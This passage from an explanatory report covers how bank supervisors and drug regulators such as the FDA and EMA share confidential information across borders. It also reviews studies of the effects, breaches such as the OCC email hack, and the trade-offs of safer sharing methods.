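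An earlier version, *Cooperation Externalities* (2022), explains the method using the Royal Bank of Scotland, which had subsidiaries in nine countries. In 2008 the United Kingdom had an agreement with only one of those countries, Mexico. The next year it signed agreements with Ireland, Poland and Romania. Outside Argentina, the share of the bank's foreign assets covered by agreements rose from 0.1% to 93%. If agreements push risk elsewhere, the Argentine subsidiary should then have lent more.

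Lending in Argentina might have grown for many other reasons, so the strictest version of the test compares two subsidiaries in the same country whose parents also share a home country. Suppose a second British bank owned a subsidiary in Argentina but had no business in Ireland, Poland or Romania. Both subsidiaries would face the same Argentine economy, the same British and Argentine supervisors, and the same relations between those supervisors, but the new agreements would affect only the Royal Bank of Scotland. This design is much more convincing than the one based on UN votes, though it still assumes that nothing the bank was planning in Argentina led Britain to sign with Ireland.

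In the 2022 version, a one-standard-deviation increase in agreement coverage across the rest of the group was associated with 20% more lending by a subsidiary and more debt relative to the subsidiary's capital. Banks moved less lending into a subsidiary if its own supervisor had an agreement with the home supervisor or with the group's other host supervisors. Records of syndicated loans, which are large loans that several banks make together, also showed that groups were more likely to lend through a given subsidiary when agreements covered more of their other operations, especially if the loan was risky.

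The study's 2022 version put the distortion of foreign lending at 16%, using data up to 2013. The final sample runs to 2019 and includes groups from 47 home countries, according to Beck. The direction of the effect stayed the same while its size changed, so the direction is probably more reliable than the exact figure of 21%.

These results could explain why agreements seemed not to make the largest banks safer. A bank with three subsidiaries, two in countries with agreements, can move risky loans only to the third, where there may be few borrowers, while a bank with thirty subsidiaries, half of them outside any agreement, has fifteen places to choose from. The 2022 study measured the Z-score of the whole group, which would not improve if the bank moved a risky loan from Ireland to Brazil.

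Beck and colleagues offer this explanation but have not tested it against the alternatives. Large banks may take risks because they expect a government to rescue them, whatever their supervisors know. Their supervisors had also been meeting for decades before they signed many agreements, so a formal agreement may have added little. The benefit of coverage seemed to grow faster as coverage approached 100%, which fits the explanation that banks move risk, since at full coverage a bank has nowhere left to move it. But the p-value was 11%, so this evidence is weak.

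A country can have many agreements and still have big gaps in coverage. The United Kingdom has many, but the average coverage of British banking groups in the 2022 version was only about 20%. In Panama, Costa Rica and the Dominican Republic it was above 90%, because the region's banks operate in the countries that belong to Central America's council of bank supervisors. Beck and colleagues recommend that two supervisors planning an agreement first consult supervisors in the other countries where their banks do business.

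They also argued that countries sign too many agreements because they ignore the risk that the agreements push onto other countries. According to the 2022 version, the chance that a random pair of countries cooperates would be 26 percentage points lower if countries took that risk into account. Another draft, *Incomplete coverage in supervisory cooperation and cooperation externalities*, puts the difference at 11 points. Only about 12% of the pairs in the original data had an agreement in 2013, so the chance for an average pair could not fall by 26 points. The argument may be right, but these estimates are a poor guide to how much it matters.

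The extra lending may also do some good. Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2025), in *Supervisory arbitrage and real effects*, studied 1,617 syndicated loans to 797 firms. A subsidiary lent more and charged less when agreements covered more of the rest of its banking group. Sound firms and existing customers gained most, and borrowers went on to invest more and earn higher profits. The gains to sound firms are hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that risky loans were especially likely to move. The economists suggest that foreign banks know too little about local firms to lend safely to weak ones. A host country could therefore benefit from the loans, but its supervisor would have a larger subsidiary to watch and no agreement to help it get information about the parent.

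### A signature is not a conversation

These studies all record whether supervisors signed an agreement, but not what they told each other. Silva-Buston, Ossandon Busch and Wagner (2026) acknowledge in *International Banking and Cross-border Supervisory Cooperation* that supervisors may not use their agreements in practice, especially in a crisis. They also left out informal cooperation because it is hard to identify reliably. A tip like the one the Bank of England gave the Federal Reserve about BCCI in 1989 would not appear in such data.

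A breakdown in trust wouldn't change the measured coverage of a country's banks either. Beck and colleagues know of no country that has formally cancelled an agreement, so they count a pair of countries as cooperating permanently once it has signed. But a supervisor that has lost faith in a partner can send less information or answer more slowly without cancelling the agreement.

It is also unclear whether signing creates trust or follows it. Beck and colleagues found that countries were more likely to sign if they had banks in common and were similar in such things as law, language and UN votes. Supervisors in such countries may have been talking for years, and the agreement may only have put an existing habit in writing. If so, signing would probably help two supervisors who barely know each other less than it appears to help on average.

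Even if the agreements made banks safer, sharing information may not have been the main reason. The economists could identify the type of agreement for 441 pairs. Of these, 142 had nothing stronger than an MoU on information and inspections, 220 had a college, 51 had an agreement on managing crises and 28 had a common supervisor. The later study stopped distinguishing between types of agreement because the classifications were too unreliable. Supervisors also became stricter after signing, which could make banks safer even if they shared no confidential reports.

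Research on the euro area has the same difficulty. The European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the largest euro-area banks in 2014. Beck cites studies in which banks that expected ECB supervision reduced lending and raised their capital ratios relative to banks too small to qualify. But the ECB gained the power to give those banks orders as well as access to their information. To separate the effects of these two changes, researchers would need to know what supervisors asked each other, what they received and what they did with it, and supervisors keep most of those records confidential.

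## How drug regulators share trade secrets and inspection reports

Researchers know which bank supervisors have signed agreements but little about what they tell each other. Drug regulators publish more. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States and inspects the factories that make them. It posts many of its confidentiality promises and reports how many foreign inspections it relies on each year. It needs this help because more than a third of the 13,711 drug establishments on its register in September 2025 were abroad, according to the FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*.

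### Goodwill in one document, secrecy in another

The FDA signs two kinds of document with foreign regulators. A cooperative arrangement describes what the two agencies intend, in good faith, to do together. Only a confidentiality commitment allows them to share non-public information, according to the FDA's *International Agreements & Information Sharing*. The FDA counts MoUs as cooperative arrangements, so an MoU with the FDA, unlike one between bank supervisors, doesn't allow the agencies to share non-public information.

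A confidentiality commitment allows an agency to share information but never requires it to. Each agency signs its own commitment, so sharing in both directions requires two documents. Because these commitments are separate from general cooperation, the FDA can work on general questions with a country whose secrecy law is weak without giving it any company's files.

### What the regulation asks for

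By default, the FDA must treat a foreign official like any member of the public, and a record it gives to one member of the public must generally be available to all. A company's competitors could therefore have asked for any file the FDA sent to a foreign regulator. According to the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder, the FDA shared no confidential information with foreign regulators until 1993, when it adopted an exception. The exception is in the Code of Federal Regulations at 21 CFR 20.89, which FindLaw reproduces.

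Suppose that Larch, a hypothetical American drug company, has applied to sell a new cancer drug, and Australia's regulator asks the FDA for confidential commercial information from the application. The FDA first checks that the Australian agency does similar work to its own and wants the information for cooperative regulation or law enforcement. The Australian agency must then state in writing that it has the legal authority to keep the information secret. It must also promise not to disclose the information unless Larch gives written permission or the FDA confirms in writing that it is no longer confidential.

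The FDA must also make at least one of three findings:

- Larch has agreed to the disclosure in writing.
- The disclosure would serve public health, because the foreign government would learn something about a product's safety, efficacy or quality, or about an investigation.
- The recipient is a foreign scientist working on the FDA's premises, where the FDA keeps physical control of the papers. The scientist must sign a secrecy promise and have no disqualifying financial interest in the industry.

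The public health finding is broad, so the law rarely requires the FDA to ask for the company's consent, but in practice the FDA nearly always asked. When it revised the rule in the Federal Register (2000), the FDA reported that companies had consented to almost every such disclosure, that most went to other developed countries, and that the disclosures had generally helped the companies by speeding up decisions on their products.

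Drug companies and a trade association still objected to the revision. One commenter asked the FDA to require the company's consent for every disclosure to an international organisation, or at least to tell the company afterwards what it had shared. The FDA refused both requests because a company that has committed fraud would be unlikely to consent, and a notice could warn it that a foreign government was about to act against its product. A company therefore may not learn of a disclosure made without its consent.

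The same revision extended the rule to official international organisations, which it had not covered during an epidemic of kidney failure in Haiti. Nearly 90 children died in the epidemic, which investigators traced to contaminated liquid acetaminophen, a painkiller, from a local factory. The FDA examined the manufacturer and wrote a report. The Pan American Health Organization, which was helping Haiti's health ministry, asked for a copy. Because the report contained confidential commercial information and the rule covered only governments, the FDA withheld it until it learned that others had already made the information public. Since 2000, official international organisations have been able to receive such information if they make the same written promises as a government, but they can't pass it on to their member countries without permission from the company or the FDA.

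The FDA also stopped requiring written commitments for drafts of its own rules and guidance that contain no company's secrets. Some foreign officials hadn't known who in their government could sign such a commitment, or whether it would count as a treaty, so the FDA had lost chances to work with them on the drafts. Under its staff manual, *Confidentiality Commitments; Responding to Unauthorized Disclosure of Non-Public Information* (2023), the FDA once again generally expects a signed commitment for these drafts.

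If a government breaks its promise, the FDA's main sanction is to stop cooperating with it, much as the OCC could stop sending reports to the PRA.

### Why trade secrets needed their own law

The 1993 exception largely left out trade secrets about how a company makes a drug. Section 301(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act forbids the FDA to disclose them, and an agency's regulation can't override an act of Congress. The FDA could send them abroad only if the company expressly authorised it in writing, though a visiting scientist could see them on the FDA's premises.

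This was a serious limitation for inspection reports. An inspector who thinks a machine could contaminate a sterile drug has to describe the machine and how the factory uses it. Without the company's authorisation, the FDA had to remove such passages, which could be the ones another regulator most needed.

Congress gave the FDA the missing power in July 2012 by adding section 708(c) to the same Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Food and Drugs*, the FDA must first certify that the foreign government has the authority and a "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets, and only the FDA Commissioner can do this. The foreign government must then promise in writing to protect the information until the company permits its release or the US government declares a relevant public health emergency.

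Even then, the FDA can send trade secrets in only two situations. It can share information about a factory inspection if the foreign government could have obtained it anyway and will use it only for civil regulation. A regulator with the power to inspect Larch's factory itself would therefore learn from the FDA only what it already had a right to know. If the FDA has reasonable grounds to believe that a drug is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm, it can also share trade secrets for an investigation or to alert the other government that it may need to investigate. The FDA does not need the company's consent in either situation.

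| What the FDA sends | What the recipient must provide | Company's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts of the FDA's own rules | No written promise under the regulation, though FDA policy now generally expects one | Not needed |
| Confidential commercial information | Statement of authority and written promise | Usual, but not needed if disclosure serves public health |
| Manufacturing trade secrets under 21 CFR 20.89 | Statement of authority and written promise | Needed, except for visiting scientists |
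| Manufacturing trade secrets under section 708(c) | Written agreement, after certification by the Commissioner | Not needed |

Congress also protected some drug information that foreign regulators send to the FDA. If a foreign regulator voluntarily provides an inspection report under a written agreement, on condition that it stay secret, the FDA can refuse to release it under the Freedom of Information Act. This protection expires on the date in the agreement, or after 36 months if the agreement gives no date, and the ordinary exemptions for trade secrets then apply. Like the section that protects foreign bank supervisors' reports, this one doesn't let the agency withhold anything from Congress. It gives less protection against the courts, because the FDA must obey any US court order to disclose a report, while a US bank supervisor must obey only in cases that it or the United States has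 brought.

### The FDA and the European Union

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, has had confidentiality arrangements with the FDA since 2003. The EMA's *Confidentiality arrangements* describes exchanges that cover a medicine's whole life, from early scientific advice to reports of side effects after it goes on sale. But for the first fourteen years, the arrangements did not allow the FDA to send complete inspection reports, according to *FDA, EU Regulators Agree to Share Unredacted Inspection Reports* by lawyers at Hogan Lovells (Johnson, Wright and colleagues, 2017).

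In August 2017, five years after Congress created the new power, the FDA Commissioner used it to certify the EMA and the European Commission's health department, which then signed a new commitment covering trade secrets. The FDA told Outsourcing-Pharma that the commitment would help each side use the other's inspection findings (*FDA, EMA agree to share confidential info to further mutual recognition*, 2017).

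The EU's promise to protect the FDA's information is qualified. EU law gives the public access to documents, with exceptions for such things as commercial interests and inspections. In the commitment, which the FDA has published, the EMA and the Commission undertake to rely in good faith on any appropriate exception if someone asks for the FDA's information, but they do not promise that the exception will succeed. In the equivalent text from 2010, the FDA's *EMA Europe*, the EMA said it would not publicly disclose the information without the FDA's agreement, subject to rulings of the EU's court. The EMA's promise became more cautious as the information became more sensitive. The newer wording is probably more honest, since an agency can't promise to win every argument about an access law.

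If a court or parliamentary inquiry demands the information, the EMA will ask for permission to tell the FDA and will try to keep anything it must hand over from becoming public. The FDA makes a similar promise in its own commitment. Neither side meant these texts to create legal rights or obligations, so any legal sanctions must come from each side's domestic law, as with a bank MoU.

The EU's factory inspectors work for national authorities, so the EMA's signature alone wasn't enough to get the reports to the people who needed them most. Under the 2017 commitment, the EMA could pass trade secrets from the FDA to a member state's regulator only if that regulator had its own arrangement with the FDA covering the same information, and it had to tell the FDA promptly when it did so. It could still pass on other non-public information under its existing agreement with the member states. This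 is a stricter version of originator's consent, because the FDA approves each recipient before the EMA can share a report with it.

All 27 member states now appear to meet this condition. The FDA's *Confidentiality Commitments*, archived in February 2022, lists a drug commitment with each of them dated August 2017 or later. The commitments with Croatia, Denmark and Slovakia have the same date as the EMA's, and the latest, with Sweden, is from June 2019. The FDA's *Statement of Authority and Confidentiality Commitment from Health Directorate*, which covers Luxembourg, expressly certifies the health directorate there to receive trade secrets, and the FDA text for Romania refers to the same power. The other commitments probably follow the same model, but the list gives only their general subject and date.

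In Germany, the FDA needed commitments from regional authorities as well as federal agencies. Two federal agencies signed in 2017 and 2018, and a body representing the regional authorities made a commitment on their behalf in October 2019. The FDA therefore needed far more than one agreement to cover Europe. The EBA, by contrast, assesses a foreign bank supervisor's secrecy rules once for the whole EU.

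### One inspection instead of two

Regulators use the full reports mainly to avoid inspecting the same factory twice. Suppose a drug company, Larch, makes tablets near Cork and sells them in Europe and the United States. Irish inspectors visit the factory regularly, but without an agreement, the FDA would have to send its own inspectors to look at the same equipment and records. Under a mutual recognition agreement, the FDA can use the Irish inspectors' findings and send its own staff to riskier factories.

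The EU and the United States signed such an agreement in 1998 but never fully implemented the part on medicines. They revised it in 2017, and the revised version took effect that November. The EU had recognised the FDA as a whole, but the FDA assessed each member state separately because, it explained, national authorities have some discretion in how they apply EU law. The FDA recognised seven countries on the first day and finished with Slovakia in July 2019, according to the EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026).

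The FDA can recognise an authority for some factories and not others. The FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* excludes sterile drugs, among others, from its recognition of Malta. For Slovakia, it accepts only inspections of factories that make nothing but certain chemical ingredients for drugs taken by mouth. The FDA treated trust in a country's inspectors separately from permission to see trade secrets. It recognised Sweden's inspectors in November 2017, about nineteen months before Sweden's new confidentiality commitment.

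In the year to September 2025, the FDA recognised 392 routine inspections by foreign regulators and one that followed a suspected problem. Of the routine inspections, 368 were in the EU and 24 in the United Kingdom. The FDA itself made 199 routine inspections in the EU, but that figure includes inspections of medical device factories, which the agreement doesn't cover. So foreign inspectors made at least 65% of the routine drug inspections in the EU that the FDA used. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, a different FDA report, which may count differently, put the total number of recognised inspections at 44 for fiscal 2022 and 198 for fiscal 2024.

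Companies also benefit because they host fewer inspectors. Since July 2019, firms that import American medicines into the EU have not had to retest each batch if the manufacturer did the required tests in the United States.

The agreement does not currently cover vaccines or medicines made from human plasma, and either side can still inspect a factory in the other's territory. None of the inspections that the FDA recognised in fiscal 2025 took place in China or India, where it inspected more than 400 drug and device establishments itself. Since October 2025, however, the EU's national authorities have been able to postpone an inspection in a third country if the FDA has already inspected the factory, after assessing the risk in each case. The EMA encourages the company to supply the FDA's report with its application, so the information can reach a regulator without passing between governments.

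These figures show that regulators use each other's work, but not whether medicines are safer as a result. Judging that would require knowing what the FDA's inspectors found using the time they saved.

### Expert groups and shared reviews

Experts from the FDA, the EMA and other regulators also meet regularly, mostly online, in groups called clusters. Teixeira, Kweder and Saint-Raymond surveyed participants, identified about 30 clusters and described the contact between agencies as almost daily. The first cluster, on cancer drugs, dates from 2004. Since 2009, the FDA and the EMA have also routinely posted liaison officials at each other's offices.

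A cluster resembles a supervisory college, but it is organized around a subject rather than a company. In the cluster on drug safety, regulators from the United States, the EU, Japan, Canada, Australia and Switzerland discuss new risks and warn each other about expected regulatory action before announcing it. Membership varies by subject. Only the FDA and the EMA belong to the cluster on laboratory and animal studies of cancer drugs, while seven regulators belong to the one on generic drugs.

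Regulators share most intensively in Project Orbis, which the FDA began in May 2019 with Australia and Canada so that several countries could review the same cancer drug at once. The FDA's *Project Orbis* now lists six more partners: Brazil, Israel, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

How closely the regulators work together depends on when the company applies. If Larch applies to the FDA and the British regulator, the MHRA, within a month of each other, they can review the drug side by side. British staff can attend the FDA's internal review meetings, and the two agencies may reach decisions at about the same time. If Larch applies in Britain later, the reviews may still overlap, but the decisions will come at different times. The MHRA's *Project Orbis* explains that if the FDA has already decided, it can send its finished reviews. According to the FDA, some agencies prefer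 to wait for the finished reviews because they have too few staff to keep up with a joint review. Each country makes its own decision in every case.

All of this depends on the company's consent. The FDA provides a template letter for the company to authorise it to share any data or information about the application, and asks for a separate letter for each foreign agency. Larch could therefore let the FDA share its information with Canada's regulator but not with Brazil's. The MHRA takes part only if the company's British affiliate also agrees.

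By November 2023, companies had submitted 369 applications through Orbis, with an average of three countries taking part in each review (Eglovitch, 2023, *FDA notes “continued growth” of Orbis collaborative review program*). At that time, Orbis made up 40% of the FDA oncology division's workload. The MHRA lists 29 approvals through Orbis between May 2021 and June 2026.

### Why warnings cost drug regulators less

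Larch's drug is the same in every country, and Larch sends much the same evidence to each regulator that it asks for approval, so one regulator can add mainly its own analysis or an inspection that the others haven't made. In Tarn's college, by contrast, each supervisor oversees a different part of the bank, and none can add up the shipping loans without figures from the others. A drug regulator left out of the exchange can still review the drug, though more slowly, while a host supervisor left out of a college may have no other way to learn about the parent bank.

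Larch also usually wants the regulators to share its information, because it can't sell the drug in a country until the regulator there approves it. Tarn has no similar reason to want the Irish supervisor to read about its bad loans. But Larch would have good reason to refuse consent if the FDA suspected it had falsified its trial results, which is why the law lets the FDA share without consent. If regulators always needed consent, they could still work together well on approvals, but they couldn't share most warnings.

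Commercial interests can also discourage a company from sharing good news. Ringger and Wissinger reported at a conference in November 2026 that participation in Project Orbis fell noticeably in 2025 (*Project Orbis Participation in the Context of Evolving U.S. Drug Pricing Policies*). They suggest that American policies linking domestic drug prices to those abroad may be a cause, since early approval in a low-price country could then reduce what a company earns in the United States. The data for 2025 are still incomplete, and the timing alone can't establish the cause.

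Drug regulators' own incentives differ even more from those of bank supervisors. In the invented example, the OCC's warning led Ireland to ring-fence Tarn's subsidiary, which raised the expected cost to the United States. But if the FDA warns the EMA that a drug is contaminated, European patients stop taking it and American patients are no worse off. A leak is also less dangerous than in banking, where news of a bank's weakness can cause it to fail, because news of contamination may hurt the company but doesn't make the drug more harmful.

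There are probably exceptions. If one factory supplies a scarce drug to several countries, a warning could make them compete for the remaining stock. A regulator might also hesitate to admit that it had approved a dangerous product, or want to protect an important local manufacturer. These pressures resemble the ones that kept Japan's finance ministry quiet about Daiwa, and payments between governments would not remove them.

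Governments may not share information even when companies want them to. Drug companies have shown strong interest in adding China to Project Orbis, according to the Pink Sheet's *Project Orbis Nears 30 Approvals In Oncology*, but tensions between the American and Chinese governments over exchanging information may have put the idea on hold indefinitely.

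## How shared secrets leak, and what firms do afterwards

A written promise of secrecy may restrain honest officials, but it doesn't protect information from hackers. A regulator can lose control of confidential information in four main ways. An outsider can break into its computers, or an insider can take the information out. A court, legislature or access law can compel the regulator to release it. A foreign partner can also keep it from the public but use it for a purpose the regulator never agreed to, such as collecting tax.

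### The intruder in the OCC's email

On 11 February 2025 a Microsoft security team warned the OCC about unusual activity in its email system, which Microsoft hosted. A service account, which normally runs automated tasks, was interacting with employees' mailboxes, and its logins came from a commercial service that can hide a user's location. The account had administrator privileges, so whoever controlled it could open other people's mail. The OCC disabled it the next day, according to its April letter to bank chief executives (OCC, 2025).

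Murphy and Bleiberg (2025), in *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators’ emails for over a year*, reported that hackers had gained access to the accounts of about 103 regulators at the OCC and roughly 150,000 emails, starting in May 2023. SC Media's *Hackers accessed 150,000 emails of 100 US bank regulators at OCC* dates the earliest messages to June 2023. In either case, the OCC took about twenty months to notice the breach.

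The emails and their attachments included information that banks had supplied for supervision, as well as the OCC's own non-public material. The OCC (2025) told Congress that some of it was highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Banks feared that the hackers had also taken more damaging material, because banks regularly send the OCC assessments of weak points in their computer networks and sometimes send it the contents of National Security Letters. These letters are secret government demands that can identify the targets of terrorism and espionage investigations. In mid-April the OCC still had not told banks whether the stolen emails included information about their cyber defences, and it was unclear who the hackers were.

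The OCC was also slow to say how serious the breach was. On 26 February the OCC (2025) reported a "limited number" of affected accounts and no sign of impact on the financial sector. On 8 April it told Congress that the breach was a major incident. Some banks learned the extent of the breach only from press reports that month. Rodney Hood, the agency's acting head, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for any missed internal findings.

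The hack may also have exposed foreign supervisors' secrets. According to Murphy and Bleiberg, the hackers got into the mailboxes of the OCC's international banking supervisors, who are among the staff most likely to correspond with colleagues abroad. The OCC's notices to Congress and to the banks don't mention foreign authorities. If the PRA had emailed its findings on Tarn's London branch to one of those mailboxes, the leak would have been, for the PRA, a breach by a foreign partner.

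### How the banks responded

JPMorgan Chase and BNY stopped sending the OCC information electronically, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025). Banking Dive cites a report that Bank of America did the same. Citigroup did not, and it was under a formal OCC order at the time, which may have made it reluctant to antagonize the regulator. But a source told Banking Dive that Citigroup hadn't usually emailed such material anyway.

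David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, told Robertson and colleagues that the banks' pause signalled "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC". That seems too strong, since OCC examiners could still see information at the banks' own offices. Sagalow (2025) reported that Carleton Goss, another former OCC lawyer, thought the banks' position was reasonable because they also owe confidentiality to other parties.

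The disruption lasted for months. On 9 June SIFMA (2025), a trade association for securities firms and banks, wrote to the Treasury secretary with three other associations. They said that firms were still reconnecting to the OCC's systems, and complained that some local examiners had kept asking for sensitive files through the usual channels while headquarters investigated the breach. The OCC had provided independent assurances about some of its systems, but the associations objected to any firm having to reconnect before completing its own security tests. JPMorgan and BNY declined to comment on the pause, and it is unclear when either ended it.

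In July 2026 the three main federal bank regulators agreed on new procedures that gave banks some of what they wanted. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) lets a bank tell examiners which of the files they request it considers highly sensitive, such as network diagrams or plans for replacing its chief executive. The examiners then consider whether they can read those files at the bank or on its systems, or accept a redacted version or a summary. The agencies still make the final decision, and examiners who need a copy for their records can take one with their superiors' approval.

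The agencies also promised to tell affected banks about a serious breach within 72 hours. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, points out that a binding rule requires banks to report their own serious breaches within 36 hours, while nobody can enforce the regulators' promise. The 72 hours begin only once the agency has reason to believe the information was compromised and has identified the affected banks. In 2025 the OCC was still reviewing the stolen emails two months after it found the intruder, so for many banks the 72 hours might not have begun.

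### Stolen and altered vaccine files

The European Medicines Agency announced in December 2020 that hackers had broken into its systems. It was then assessing the first covid-19 vaccines, and the hackers had accessed documents submitted by Pfizer and BioNTech for their joint vaccine and by Moderna for its own. The stolen files began to appear online in January. *Cyberattack* (Mezher, 2021) reports that an Italian security firm found a forum post containing more than 33 megabytes of them.

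The leak included the agency's internal emails from November about how it was evaluating the vaccines. The EMA said the hackers had manipulated some of the emails before publishing them, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. It later explained that the individual emails were genuine, but the hackers had combined messages from different mailboxes and added titles.

This kind of leak is especially hard to answer because a regulator can't prove that someone has altered a confidential email without showing people the original. The genuine parts were also awkward, because they showed officials worrying about the quality of some batches of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. The journalist Serena Tinari reported in the *BMJ* in March 2021 that one email passed on encouraging news about newer batches from an unnamed source in the United States. So the breach in Amsterdam also exposed information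 that someone in the United States had given the agency, or one of its contacts, in confidence.

In its public updates, the EMA said little about how it had discovered the intrusion and did not name a culprit. After the theft, the EU still authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 21 December and Moderna's on 6 January, so both companies evidently kept supplying what the agency needed. It isn't publicly known whether they became more careful about how they sent it.

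The companies, like Larch, needed the regulator's approval, but JPMorgan gets no comparable reward for sending the OCC a list of weak points in its network. After a breach, a firm is probably more likely to withhold information if it gains nothing by sharing it, which is usually the case with information about its own weaknesses.

In both cases, the hackers broke into the authority that had received the information directly from the firms, so refusing to share it with foreign regulators would not have prevented either breach. But sharing creates more copies, which gives hackers more places to steal the information from.

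### Insiders, courts and foreign partners

Some leaks come from staff rather than hackers. In 2014 Rohit Bansal, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, was working at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. A former colleague still at the New York Fed gave him confidential supervisory documents, and Bansal used such information to advise a bank he had once supervised. Both men pleaded guilty to a minor criminal charge. Goldman, which had itself reported the leak, paid penalties of $50 million to New York State and $36 million to the Federal Reserve.

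Careless leaks can do as much damage as leaks made for advantage. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which protects customers of American financial firms, disclosed that an employee had sent confidential records about dozens of firms to a personal email account. The bureau's inspector general later found that it did not properly limit staff access to such information. According to SIFMA's 2025 letter, the bureau also had no defined process for telling firms about a breach. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve's inspector general also found that the Fed had failed to keep critical economic information from "foreign adversaries", according to *Fed officials mishandled sensitive information* (Campbell, 2026).

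Compelled disclosure usually takes longer and happens in the open. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice let the EMA release a clinical trial report to another drug company that had asked for it, although PTC Therapeutics, which had submitted the report, argued that all of it was confidential. In an older banking case, Price Waterhouse wrote a secret report for the Bank of England in 1991 about fraud at BCCI. Twenty years later, a British tribunal ordered the Treasury to give the accounting professor Prem Sikka names that it had blacked out of its copy. BCCI no longer existed by then, so the disclosure could not cause a run on the bank, but it could still embarrass some of the people named.

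Little is publicly known about leaks by foreign partners. One leak came from the international network of supervisors. In November 2009 the *Financial Times* published an unreleased list of 24 banks and six insurers that regulators had picked out for closer cross-border supervision. Officials in several countries had worked on the list, and the newspaper did not say who had supplied it. The leak did little harm because most of the names were easy to guess. Leaking an examiner's opinion of one of those banks would have done more harm.

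The closest well-known case of information being used for another purpose involves SWIFT, the payment-messaging company, although no regulator passed on the data. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed payment records from SWIFT's American data centre to trace terrorists' money. SWIFT held the records only to deliver its customers' messages. The central banks that oversee SWIFT learned about the subpoenas in 2002 and kept the arrangement secret for about four years, until newspapers revealed it in June 2006. Many European politicians thought the central banks should have revealed it themselves.

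The shortage of public cases is weak evidence that foreign partners can be trusted with confidential information. A supervisor that suspects a partner of misusing information will often prefer to complain privately, because it still needs the partner's help and publicity would worry its own banks. It may also never discover the misuse. If the PRA quietly gave the tax authorities a tip based on the OCC's report, Tarn would see only an unusually well-targeted tax inspection.

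### What each extra holder adds

Suppose that *n* authorities hold a confidential report, and that each has the same probability *p* of leaking it in a given year, whatever happens at the others. The chance that none of them leaks it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Nobody knows the true value of *p*. If it were 3%, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of a leak within a year would be 8.7% with three holders and 26% with ten. If the report stayed sensitive for five years, those chances would rise to 37% and 78%.

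In practice, some holders are more careful than others. Suppose nine holders each have a 1% chance of leaking the report in a year and a tenth has a 20% chance. The total risk is 27%, about the same as for ten holders at 3% each. Removing the careless holder cuts the risk to 8.6%, while removing a careful one barely changes it. Who holds the report can therefore matter more than how many hold it, so supervisors have good reason to check a partner's reliability as well as its secrecy law.

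Independence is also a poor assumption, because several authorities may use the same email provider or college website, and a flaw there could expose all of them at once. When holders tend to fail together, the formula overstates the chance of at least one leak. If they always failed together, the chance would be 3% for ten holders, the same as for one.

Other kinds of dependence make a leak more likely than the formula predicts. A hacker who wants one particular report can try each holder in turn until one is breached. Insiders may also feel safer leaking a document that forty other people have seen. In both cases *p* rises with *n*. If having ten holders raised *p* from 3% to 5%, the chance of a leak within a year would be 40%.

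The formula counts authorities, but the risk of a leak also depends on how many copies each one holds. A report in thirty mailboxes at the OCC is more exposed than one on a single restricted server. Supervisors could avoid some copies without learning any less. In SIFMA's 2025 letter, the associations said that examiners typically made 75 to 100 additional requests during an examination, and that a quarter of these duplicated requests from other agencies.

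### What safer sharing costs

Most other protections make the information less useful. SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) describes many of the methods that banks already use with their supervisors, and supervisors could use most of them with each other.

| Method | What it helps prevent | What the reader loses |
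|---|---|---|
| Read-only secure site | Stray copies on the reader's own systems | The ability to put figures into a spreadsheet or search them alongside other files |
| Reading in person | Theft from the reader's computers | Time, travel, and help from colleagues who stayed at home |
| Individually marked copies | Leaks by insiders who fear discovery | Very little |
| Summary | Exposure of details | The evidence needed to check the conclusions |
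| Excerpts or redactions | Exposure of unrelated secrets | Context, and things nobody thought to ask about |
| Spoken briefing | Theft of a document | An exact record of what the speaker said |

A read-only site is safer than email, but it can't stop a reader from photographing the screen, and it still attracts hackers. In February 2026 an outside researcher found a flaw in BankNet, the OCC's secure site for exchanging files with banks, although the agency had asked two security firms to review it after the email breach. The OCC took the site and related systems offline, fixed the flaw and found that nobody except the researcher had got in.

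Marking means giving each recipient a slightly different version, for example with small changes in wording or spacing, so that a leaked copy can be traced. This can deter an official who wants to keep his job but not a hacker, though it may show whose system was hacked. Marking fails if the leaker only describes the contents, as a source could easily have done with the list of thirty firms.

Spoken briefings can be useful when the supervisor mainly needs to know that something is coming, such as an unannounced merger. But the listener usually takes notes, which then need the same protection as a document.

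If the OCC can read Tarn's files only on Tarn's own computers, the files stay under Tarn's control and Tarn can record which pages the examiners open. Tarn could then work out which loans worried them. The examiners also need evidence they can still consult if Tarn later disputes their findings, which is one reason the agencies kept the right to take copies.

The trade associations want to go further than the agencies did. They argue that banks should not hand over the results of simulated attacks on their networks, and that examiners do not have a strong enough need to see succession plans. Their security argument is good, but banks also have an interest in showing their supervisors less. A supervisor that never sees the results of a simulated attack has to trust the bank's claim that it has fixed the problems.

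Summaries carry a similar danger between supervisors. Suppose the OCC sends the Irish supervisor two paragraphs on Tarn's shipping loans instead of the examiners' full chapter. A thief who stole the summary would get much less, but the OCC would decide what Ireland learns, when it may fear that Ireland will ring-fence the subsidiary. An Irish examiner could instead read the whole chapter in Washington and take home only the figures needed to add up the loans. That would take a flight and a few days' work, which is reasonable for a bank in trouble but too much for every routine report in a college of twenty supervisors.

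## What governments receive from AI developers and what they pass to each other

Bank supervisors have been collecting confidential information for decades, but governments only recently began collecting confidential reports from AI developers. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, Congress has not passed a general law on AI, so many of these reports go to state offices. California has required them since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will from January 2027.

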